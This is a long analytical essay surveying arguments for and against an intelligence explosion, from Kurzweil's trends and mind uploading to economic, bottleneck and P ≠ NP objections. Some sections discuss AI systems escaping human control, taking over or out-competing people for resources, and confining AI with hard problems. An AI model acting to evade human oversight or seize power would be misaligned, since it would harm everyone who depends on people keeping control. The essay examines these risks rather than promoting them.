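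Kurzweil also charted the major events of evolution and human history, which seem to arrive at ever shorter intervals. This evidence is weak, because anyone compiling such a list will remember more of the recent events. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had also published on the apparent acceleration, proposed a test in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). The exponential trend implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, and he thought such events were already overdue. The year 2025 was eventful for AI, but it did not produce more milestones than the century that brought antibiotics, the atomic bomb, the computer and the Moon landing. The technologies on Kurzweil's other charts may also be a biased sample. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses him of cherry-picking, since many technologies have not followed his law. Airliners, for instance,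 cruise no faster than they did in the 1960s.

Modis thinks the trends will level off because all natural growth follows S-curves. A simple one is X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Early on, it looks just like an exponential. When the matching exponential is 15% above it, the S-curve has reached about 13% of its ceiling, which leaves room for roughly a sevenfold increase. Modis concluded from US oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip that once a trend is large enough to disrupt society, its ceiling is at most about fourteen times higher, which would be far too little for a singularity.

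But a fitted S-curve is a poor guide to where growth will level off. Modis used the same method to forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33% of the population. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about two thirds of the world's population was online by 2023. Modis had allowed for a second wave of growth after a decade's lull, which is close to Kurzweil's point that new S-curves take over from old ones. Modis answers that a series of S-curves fits inside a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil agrees that physics eventually sets a limit but does not expect it to matter this century. They disagree about how high that limit is, which neither man's curves show.

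### From cheap computing to merged minds

Kurzweil needs several more steps to get from fast computers to immortality. He estimates the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that perform 200 calculations per second. Fast hardware alone does not think, so he proposes copying the brain's methods. Researchers could slice and scan a frozen brain, or send robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living one. Engineers could then run the same methods on circuits millions of times faster than neurons, and a machine that had learned French could copy that knowledge to every other machine. People would gain these advantages by connecting their own brains to such hardware. Their biological thinking would stay the same size while the nonbiological part kept growing, and would soon be the smaller of the two.

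Genetic medicine and tiny robots are supposed to keep the body going in the meantime. *The Singularity Is Nearer* relies on the idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. From then on, those with access to it need not die of old age. Researchers would not have to cure ageing all at once, but they would have to keep up that pace indefinitely.

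Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves disputed the step about the brain in a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises it, human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected the first route to meet a "complexity brake". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their explanation that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Progress in understanding the brain would then slow down, but Kurzweil's argument depends on it speeding up.

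In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book. He answered this kind of objection, as he had with Kelly, by arguing that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome that specifies it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. That limits the length of the specification, but even a short specification can be hard to work out from the brain it produces. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), Lincoln Cannon argued instead that with good enough scanning, people could simulate a brain without understanding it.

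Since then, developers have advanced AI mainly by building systems from scratch. They trained language models on text without first working out how the brain produces language, so the complexity brake did little to slow them. The brake remains a serious obstacle to brain interfaces and uploading, which need either a detailed understanding of the brain or an extremely detailed scan of it. Kurzweil's steps may therefore happen in a different order, with very capable machines arriving well before anyone can merge with them.

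### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec was more willing than Kurzweil to accept a future in which machines continue without humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described future robots as humanity's offspring and the heirs to its culture, and he was fairly content for them to take over as children do from their parents. On this view, replacement by machines could count as a success. The comparison assumes that the robots would carry on something humans care about, which pessimists doubt. It also offers little comfort to people who do not want to be replaced yet.

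For people who want to come along, Moravec imagined uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, scans a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient can switch between the layer and its simulation to check that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes the layer and starts on the next. When the skull is empty, the surgeon connects the finished simulation to a new body.

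Chalmers, whose article on the singularity also covers uploading, uses a thought experiment to examine whether an uploaded person would be conscious. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same work, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared, it would have to go either suddenly, when a single neuron among billions was replaced, or gradually, which would at some stage leave a person who sincerely reports bright colours while barely experiencing any. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that the person would most likely stay fully conscious. However, somebody who thinks that consciousness depends on living tissue can accept the gradual loss, since the chips would produce the same reports either way.

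### Would the upload be you?

An upload could be conscious and still be a different person from the original. Chalmers sets out an argument on each side. In the hopeful one, surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain every month with circuits that work the same way. He surely survives the first operation, and after each later one he is the same person he was the month before. It follows that he is still the same person after 100 months, when his brain is wholly artificial. Arguments of this form can mislead, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing nearly all of them does. But anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say that one particular month's operation kills the patient, or that survival comes in degrees.

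The duplication objection is that an upload that destroys the brain seems to kill one person and create another. Kurzweil imagined someone scanning him in his sleep without harming his brain, starting up a computerised "new Ray", and then telling him that nobody needs his old brain any more. He might wish new Ray well, but he would conclude that new Ray is a different person, because he himself is still there. If the copy isn't him while he is alive, killing him can hardly turn it into him.

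Kurzweil saw that the two arguments conflict. Gradual replacement has the same result as copying him and then killing him. If the copy is not him, the product of gradual replacement apparently isn't either, even though nobody saw him disappear. But his body constantly replaces its atoms, and people don't normally think that this kills them. He left the puzzle open in the 2001 essay.

The conflict depends on assuming that only the end result matters. Many people would say the process matters too, because gradual replacement preserves a single stream of thought while copying starts a second one. Parfit offered a different solution in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's psychology, such as memories, character and intentions, and that this can happen without strict identity. Anyone who agrees has much less reason to fear uploading.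 Chalmers was unsure about the underlying philosophy, but he considered gradual uploading by far the safest kind and was reasonably confident that he would survive it. He would choose it over staying in an increasingly slow biological body.

If people survive uploading, the transcendence scenario offers much longer lives to those who are alive when it happens. If they don't, everyone who uploads dies, and the scenario offers Moravec's inheritance instead.

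### A more modest optimism

Much of the recent optimism comes from people who run AI companies and therefore have an interest in it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines AI systems that can work on a task for days or weeks as a smart employee would, with millions of copies running at once. He thinks they could fit a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years, helping to cure most diseases, treat mental illness and speed up growth in developing countries. He rejects the idea of a transformation in seconds or days, because experiments take time and human institutions change slowly.

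Amodei's argument rests on much weaker assumptions than Kurzweil's. It could work if AI matched the best human scientists in very large numbers, even if no AI ever designed a better AI. Amodei sees reasons why AI would tend to improve health and reduce poverty, but no comparable reason why it would favour democracy and peace.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started" but expected it to feel undramatic. AI tools were already helping his researchers build better AI, which he called a larval version of recursive self-improvement, and he expected robots eventually to build other robots. But he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

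Altman argues that exponential progress always looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back. Kelly had used almost the same observation to argue that the singularity never arrives, whereas Altman uses it as reassurance. But it is reassuring only if people have time to adapt between steps, and even smooth progress can be too fast for that.

### What people would do all day

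Bostrom, whose earlier work supplied much of the case for catastrophe, assumes a good outcome in *Deep Utopia* (2024) and asks what would then give life a purpose. Losing paid work is the smaller problem, since people could fill their time with hobbies, sport and raising children. The larger problem is that technology might also remove the point of many of these activities. A pill could make people fit without exercise, a direct change to the brain could give them knowledge without study, and a machine might look after a child better than its parents do.

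Bostrom first replies that such a life could at least be extremely pleasant, and that people able to redesign their own minds need not be bored. Many readers find pleasure alone insufficient, so he adds that people could have richer experiences and do some things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as players do in a game. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so having a machine drop it in would not serve that purpose. Other purposes come from ties to particular people and traditions. For example, a machine cannot take your place at a wedding if your friend wants you there.

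These replies address boredom and idleness better than they address the loss of meaning for someone whose work other people depend on, such as a doctor in a world without disease. In his essay, Amodei is less worried about this, pointing out that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind very much. But people can be useful without being the best, and most people today are still useful to somebody.

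### Keeping the machines on our side

Every hopeful scenario requires AI systems to keep acting in people's interests through each round of self-improvement, including the rounds after people can no longer overrule them. *Deep Utopia* assumes this at the start.

Kurzweil expects superhuman intelligences to look like "transcendent servants" to people who remain biological. Meeting those people's needs would take only a trivial portion of the machines' intellectual power. But in the same essay he says that progress "will literally get out of our control", so the machines could stop serving them. Looking after people would be easy for the machines, but that does not give them a motive to do it.

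Kurzweil thinks machines would be friendly to people because they would be derived from the design of the human brain and would continue human civilisation. This hope was reasonable when he expected AI to come from reverse-engineering the brain, but it is weaker for language models, which developers train on text. People also can't rely on merging with the machines to keep them friendly if the machines arrive first. Even after a successful merger, each person's small biological part would depend on the good behaviour of a vastly larger nonbiological part.

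The newer optimists say openly that a good outcome depends on dealing with AI's risks. Altman's plan is to solve alignment first, and then to make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely. Amodei describes the risks of AI as "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. Many pessimists would agree that aligned superintelligence could do enormous good, but they dispute the chance of getting it. Amodei sounds less sure in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield the power that AI is about to give them.

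## The case that progress stays gradual

Many people who expect neither catastrophe nor transcendence still think AI will keep improving, and some think it will surpass humans. They doubt only that the improvement will accelerate uncontrollably. One reason is that advances may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Another is that people may take decades to put even very capable systems to use.

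### How much growth an explosion needs

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. Most proponents of the hypothesis expect intelligence to increase by several orders of magnitude in a short time, and exponential growth is often too slow for that. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, or twenty years with a doubling every two years. The usual model of an explosion is therefore hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

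Growth can accelerate for a while and then slow down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that people who believe in an intelligence explosion need strong evidence that rapid growth will last, not just that it has started.

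The more surprising a claim is, the stronger the evidence for it must be. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. By that estimate, another jump in the growth rate would have precedents, though two are few to generalise from. The 2022 working paper of *Against the singularity hypothesis* called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", but the published version calls them "undersupported", which fits the argument better.

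### Why improvement might slow down

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. US regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, but the research effort needed to sustain this rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

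Using AI systems as researchers could greatly increase the number of researchers, though it would not make new ideas easier to find. Progress speeds up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Economists have tried to measure whether that would happen in AI research. It can't be inferred from the drug and crop figures, because better drugs don't produce more drug researchers.

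A second reason to expect slowing is that some steps may be hard to improve. If a program spends a tenth of its running time on a step nobody can speed up, the whole program can run at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Thorstad expects self-improvement to contain steps like this, since better hardware needs mines, factories and a lot of energy. Even so, a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one, and researchers could start work on the slow step itself. Bottlenecks are therefore a better argument against growth through many orders of magnitude than against a short burst.

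Experiments may be one such bottleneck. Hendrik Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models a researcher who must choose which hypothesis to test next. A researcher of intelligence β picks the best hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of a productive pick is β + (1 − β)r. A researcher with β = 0.9 is then at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, and only when productive hypotheses are extremely rare. If one in ten is productive, the smarter researcher is about 4.8 times as fast. Each test also takes the same time regardless of the researcher's intelligence. In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always chose correctly needed 902 units of time in a physical field and 9.4 in a digital one, where tests were a hundred times faster.

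The limit on the advantage comes partly from how the model defines intelligence, which can't exceed 1 and improves only the choice of hypothesis, not the design of faster or more informative tests. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields, which include much of AI research.

Thorstad's other main reason is that more computing power seems to produce disappointingly little intelligence. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that if intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

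But whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, a logarithmic scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Nobody has shown which is the better measure of intelligence, so the survey supports Thorstad less than it appears to.

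### The arguments on the other side

Thorstad also finds the positive case for an explosion weak. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also treats intelligence and the ability to design machines as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

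In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence, I, improves as the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If design effort grows in proportion to I because the system is improving itself, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, the rate of improvement is proportional to I², which gives hyperbolic growth. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, it cancels the increase in design effort and growth is linear.

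To justify the claim that systems become easier to improve (falling recalcitrance), Bostrom supposed that their capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, about as it had historically. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since it rose eighteenfold, and that doubling the transistors does not double the intelligence.

The first reply is weaker than it seems. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-millionfold between 1971 and 2014. Although each doubling took more research effort, the effort per added transistor still fell enormously, almost as fast as 1/I, and Bostrom's equation uses effort per unit. Thorstad's objection therefore depends mainly on his second reply, which brings back the problem of how to measure intelligence. Even so, Bostrom needed a reason to think intelligence had been doubling, and the growth in transistor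 counts isn't one.

If an explosion is unlikely, the argument for catastrophe needs other support. Slower progress would give rivals time to catch up and governments time to react, making it harder for a single system to take control. Thorstad mentions Carlsmith's report as an argument that doesn't depend on an explosion, but objects that it doesn't show in enough detail how hacking, money and social influence would together permanently defeat humanity.

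### Walsh's six arguments and Yampolskiy's reply

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but gave six arguments for doubting that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. Roman Yampolskiy had earlier made much the same arguments, but in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) he thought they were weaker than they looked.

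Walsh argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answered that nobody has ever spent thousands of years training a dog, and that an old processor too slow to recognise live speech could do it if it ran faster. But the processor would succeed only because somebody had already written the speech program, and the dog has no equivalent program for chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a better answer, which is that Walsh's argument is weaker if engineers can emulate brains. A sped-up copy of a human researcher would already know how to do research.

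Walsh also asked why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Yampolskiy appealed to the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a computer can. This doesn't help much, because a 1980s home computer would meet the same standard if it had unlimited memory, and those computers never started an intelligence explosion. A simpler reason the human level matters is that humans currently do the AI research, so a machine at that level could take over from them. Walsh replied that people may not be intelligent enough to build a machine that could start the process.

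Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had greatly improved speech recognition without improving deep learning itself. People, too, can learn a new skill much more easily than they can improve their general ability to learn. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence would by definition outdo humans at AI research, but he admitted that Walsh's objection was probably the strongest of the six. The speech recognisers in Walsh's example could not have improved deep learning, because they could not write a program or plan an experiment. Current language models can do both to some extent, so the example is now weaker evidence. Walsh's distinction still holds, because a system could be good at writing code and still be poor at finding the ideas that make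 the next system better.

Walsh illustrated diminishing returns with much the same example as Chalmers, in which each gain is half the one before and the total never passes a ceiling. Yampolskiy countered with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit even though its terms keep shrinking, so diminishing returns need not impose a ceiling. But the total takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 10⁴³ to pass 100, so a machine that improved in this way would progress very gradually.

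Walsh's remaining arguments concern physical limits and the limits that computational complexity puts on what any computer can solve. He saw no reason to think humans were near the limits on intelligence, but little reason to think the limits were far above us. Yampolskiy thought they might be too distant to matter, but neither man could estimate how distant they were.

### Faster is not the same as smarter

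Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, tried to define what it would mean for intelligence to explode. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure gives each agent a score between 0 and 1 for its average performance across all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer can run, gets the top score, and if intelligence has a maximum, it apparently can't explode.

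Hutter argues that whether intelligence appears to level off or explode can depend on the scale used to measure it. If a chess program's score I equals the time t, it approaches its maximum of 1 as t approaches 1, but the rescaled score 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but he notes that in a society of near-perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide which ones survive. He doubts that humans are already close to the top of the scale, though he can't rule it out.

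Like Chalmers, he separates intelligence from speed. A society of software minds could live in a simulated world on computers that keep getting faster. If the minds and their surroundings sped up together, the inhabitants would notice no change, except that the world outside would seem to slow down. To people outside, the society would become too fast to follow and eventually look like random noise. Neither group would observe an intelligence explosion. If the owners of the computers used the extra power to run more minds instead, each mind would stay about as intelligent as before, although the society as a whole might become cleverer.

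This argument is about what to call the event, and it doesn't make people outside the computers any safer. Hutter himself thinks this century may see a technological explosion that deserves the name "singularity". People could watch from a safe distance if the computers became more efficient without taking up more matter, but if the computers spread, they would compete with people for resources, and Hutter expects people to lose. People outside would also find it hard to tell a century of ordinary research done in a few weeks from superior intelligence.

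### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that how fast AI can improve matters less than people suppose. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy.

In his presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. People then learn to use the product, and eventually organisations and laws adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does little to speed up the later stages.

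*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up published in September 2025, points out that air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though everyone can see the problems this causes. AI products can spread slowly too. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, hardly anyone was using them. That changed when the company made ChatGPT switch to them automatically. The guide therefore doesn't treat a disappointing new model as support for its view, or an impressive one as evidence against it. Its authors predicted that the world in 2027 would look pretty much as it did in 2025.

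Their other main idea is that the word "intelligence" conflates capability and power, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains in a summary of the essay. Roughly, a system's capability is what it can do when someone asks, and its power is how far it can change the world. A very capable system would have little power if its permissions, its money and the machinery it runs stayed under human control. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. For the same reason, they do not think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. A system that improves its own design still faces the obstacles outside it.

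Narayanan and Kapoor also expect machines to beat people by a wide margin at relatively few real-world tasks. Enormous amounts of calculation help in chess, but they think calculation on that scale does not help predict elections, and that trained teams of human forecasters already get close to the best possible result. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have made humans optimal forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that modern human ability comes from tools and training more than from biology. This is a fair point about human history, but it makes their prediction harder to refute, since each advance in AI can count as a better tool for the human team.

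The argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and schools, where a new tool has to get past regulators and established habits. It is weaker inside an AI company, where the people who build a tool can start using it immediately, which is also where recursive self-improvement would begin. Three months after Altman described a larval version of it at OpenAI, the authors wrote in the guide that the field was nowhere close. People may also hand over power to AI systems willingly, because a system that waits for permission is less useful. The authors admit that their view is hard to combine with that of *AI 2027*, and that if they are wrong, they are probably entirely wrong.

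### Looking for an explosion in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching explosion in economic data. *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats such economic claims as weaker than the hypothesis it disputes, and worth serious consideration. Nordhaus asked how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour and materials. If it replaces them easily, computing takes over more and more of the economy as it gets cheaper, and growth accelerates. If the economy needs both in fairly fixed proportions, cheap computing takes a shrinking share of spending, and the inputs that are still expensive hold growth back.

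The first possibility should produce signs in economic statistics long before any explosion, and Nordhaus tested for several of them. Most of the tests were negative. The share of income going to the owners of capital had risen, as the model predicts, but productivity growth had not accelerated, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate today's language models, so they can't show what those models will do. A feedback loop that began inside a few companies would also take time to appear in national statistics. The tests are still good evidence that several decades of rapidly falling computing costs did not set off an economic explosion by themselves.

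### Chollet's essay and his benchmark

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that no mind is intelligent on its own. A human brain develops its abilities in a human body and culture, and most of what people can do depends on books, tools and other people. He concluded that giving a single machine a better brain would not let it rapidly outpace civilisation. Chollet added that science already improves itself, because its discoveries help scientists make more, yet it has progressed at a roughly steady rate while the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially.

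The comparison with science has the same weakness as Thorstad's pond, since machines could expand the research workforce much faster than universities can. The argument about surroundings is harder to apply to language models, which are trained on much of written culture and can use the same software tools as people.

In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and released a set of puzzles called ARC to test it. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few examples in coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. For years, AI systems did far worse on the puzzles than people, and sceptics often cited them. The best models now solve nearly all of the original kind. A third version, released in March 2026, puts the system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. People can solve all of these, but the best of the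 leading models at the time scored about 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

In 2025 Chollet said he expected human-level AI in about five years, down from his earlier estimate of ten. He remains unimpressed by AI's effect on jobs. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes him as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot do any job from 2022 from start to finish. These views are compatible with the 2017 essay, which was about whether a machine could outpace civilisation, not when one would match a person. But the ARC scores make it hard to argue that progress will stay gradual because AI cannot cope with anything new.

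### An old story in new terms

Some critics think the catastrophe and transcendence scenarios are both versions of a religious story about the end of the world. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises Robert Geraci's earlier work, which traced the structure of Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. Moravec and Kurzweil both divide the world into mind and body, feel alienated by the slowness and mortality of the body, and look forward to a glorious new world of computation that people enter by uploading their minds.

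Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) extends the comparison to the pessimists. Thelot finds six stages in most apocalyptic stories: a corrupted world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue by a higher power, and utopia. In the AI version, the suffering is mass unemployment, the threat is superintelligence, and the rescuer is the researcher who solves alignment. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter more as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" than for policy.

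That conclusion does not follow, because an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Thelot's own examples of a secular rescue include scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. That story fits the template, but asteroids do hit the Earth, and astronomers are right to look for them. The template also fits some AI scenarios badly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, machines kill everyone, including the believers, and no paradise follows.

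In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) draws a more useful distinction between "pulp" singularities and scientific hypotheses. Eden also attributes the danger to indifference, unlike religious stories, where demons act out of malice.

The comparison is still a good reason to discount how certain a prophet sounds and to look at the argument instead. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, none of which has happened. The list could hardly include a correct prediction, since nobody would be left to add it, but it does show how readily people believe that they live at the end of history. Wishful thinking can also bias people in the other direction. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and the reply's author admits to being one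 of those people.

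## The case that P ≠ NP rules out an intelligence explosion

Some sceptics think mathematics limits what a self-improving machine could achieve. Many practical problems seem to become infeasible to solve as they grow, however good the computer. If designing a better mind is such a problem, each gain in intelligence would lead to a smaller one and the process would stall. The argument usually relies on P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

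### Easy to check, hard to solve

Suppose you are planning a dinner. You must invite Ann or Bob, Ann will come only if Carl does, and Bob and Carl refuse to sit at the same table. Inviting Ann and Carl without Bob meets every condition. This is a small case of the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list is met.

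With three possible guests, there are eight possible guest lists, so you can try them all. Each extra person doubles the number, so 100 people give about 10³⁰ lists, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. But you can check whether any one list works in minutes.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial (such as n² or n³) in the size of the input, n. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would give a polynomial-time method for every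 problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

The argument depends on the difference between polynomial and exponential growth. If a method takes n³ steps, a computer a million times faster can handle inputs 100 times larger in the same time, because 100³ is a million. With a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster computer can handle only about 20 more variables, because 2²⁰ is about a million, so a host who was limited to 100 guests would now be limited to about 120.

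P ≠ NP rules out polynomial-time methods for NP-hard problems, but it does not by itself imply that these problems need exponential time. It would allow a method that takes n^(log n) steps, which grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the stronger conjecture that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three variables in each condition, needs exponential time. Both conjectures concern worst-case hardness, meaning difficulty on the hardest inputs of each size.

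### How the explosion is supposed to stall

*The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a 2014 essay by the science fiction writer Ramez Naam, argues from chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, but chemists still can't model molecules exactly unless they have very few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods take n² steps. If designing intelligence is also an n² problem, Naam argues, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could improve on itself by only 19%, and later gains would keep shrinking, so all the gains combined would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

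In the first version of the essay, the AI designed a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern pointed out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could do better by copying itself.

In the corrected figures, if the human team has an intelligence of 1, the first AI has 2 and the series approaches 4. A machine nearly four times as good at AI research as the entire human team would still be a very serious matter. The ceiling also depends on an unstated assumption that each generation works for the same length of time and starts from scratch. If each generation instead builds on all the earlier work, the total effort needed to reach intelligence N is still N², but the AIs add to that total at a rate proportional to N, so N grows at a constant rate with no ceiling. Naam would still be right that there is no explosion. This is the case in Bostrom's model where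 rising difficulty exactly cancels the growing effort.

He also gives the real example of Intel, which uses tens of thousands of employees and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then run better design software. This feedback loop helped to sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant, so a loop need not run away. However, Intel's engineers did not become more intelligent with each generation of chips, and Good thought that gains in the designer's intelligence would make the difference.

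Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, argued that if P ≠ NP, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and better approximations will come from more hardware instead of more intelligence. He thought that writing self-improving software was probably NP-complete, because Conitzer and Sandholm had proved this for a much simpler task, dividing limited thinking time among several problems. He also described a program that speeds up other programs. Applied repeatedly to its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing.

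Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, makes a broader claim in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay for the investment firm Pebblebed. He argues that hard problems constrain any computing entity, "no matter how smart". Cryptographers already rely on this when they design codes that an attacker can break only by solving a hard problem. Adams suggests using hard problems to confine AI too, and thinks that those found in nature will confine it even if nobody tries. He concludes that fears of a godlike machine do not justify extreme restrictions on AI research.

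To get from P ≠ NP to "no intelligence explosion", these writers need five further premises:

1. AI research is an NP-hard search.
2. The cases that come up in practice are as hard as the worst ones.
3. Approximate answers are not good enough.
4. Extra hardware cannot make up for the difficulty.
5. The resulting ceiling lies near human level.

Gwern breaks the argument down in a similar way and finds every substantial premise questionable or false. Hertling (2014), another novelist, replied to Naam more mildly in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. He compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from a series of factors that nobody knows precisely.

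### Is AI research an NP-hard search?

Complexity theory classifies problems that have infinitely many inputs of increasing size. "Design a better AI" is not yet a problem of this kind, because nobody has specified what the input is or how to measure its size. Naam lets n stand for intelligence, but only by analogy with chemistry. Adams rightly complains that "intelligence" has no technical definition that would let anyone prove theorems about its limits. But without a definition, nobody can prove that producing more intelligence is NP-hard either.

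Some problems in AI research are NP-hard. One is finding the best possible weights for a neural network (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which is hard in the worst case even for very small networks. Engineers still train networks with hundreds of billions of weights by repeatedly nudging each weight in the direction that reduces the error. They have no guarantee of finding the best weights and do not need one. This is the most relevant test of the argument because AI developers actually face this problem and can train networks despite its NP-hardness.

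### Ordinary cases and worst cases

Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle formulas that would be impractical to solve if every case were as hard as the worst. Engineers use them to verify software and plan complicated operations. One planning program that Gwern cites solved a satellite problem with 19.89 million variables and about 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds. It never had to take back a guess, so the problem was easy despite its size. Practical problems often have structure that a program can exploit, such as conditions that link only a few variables at a time.

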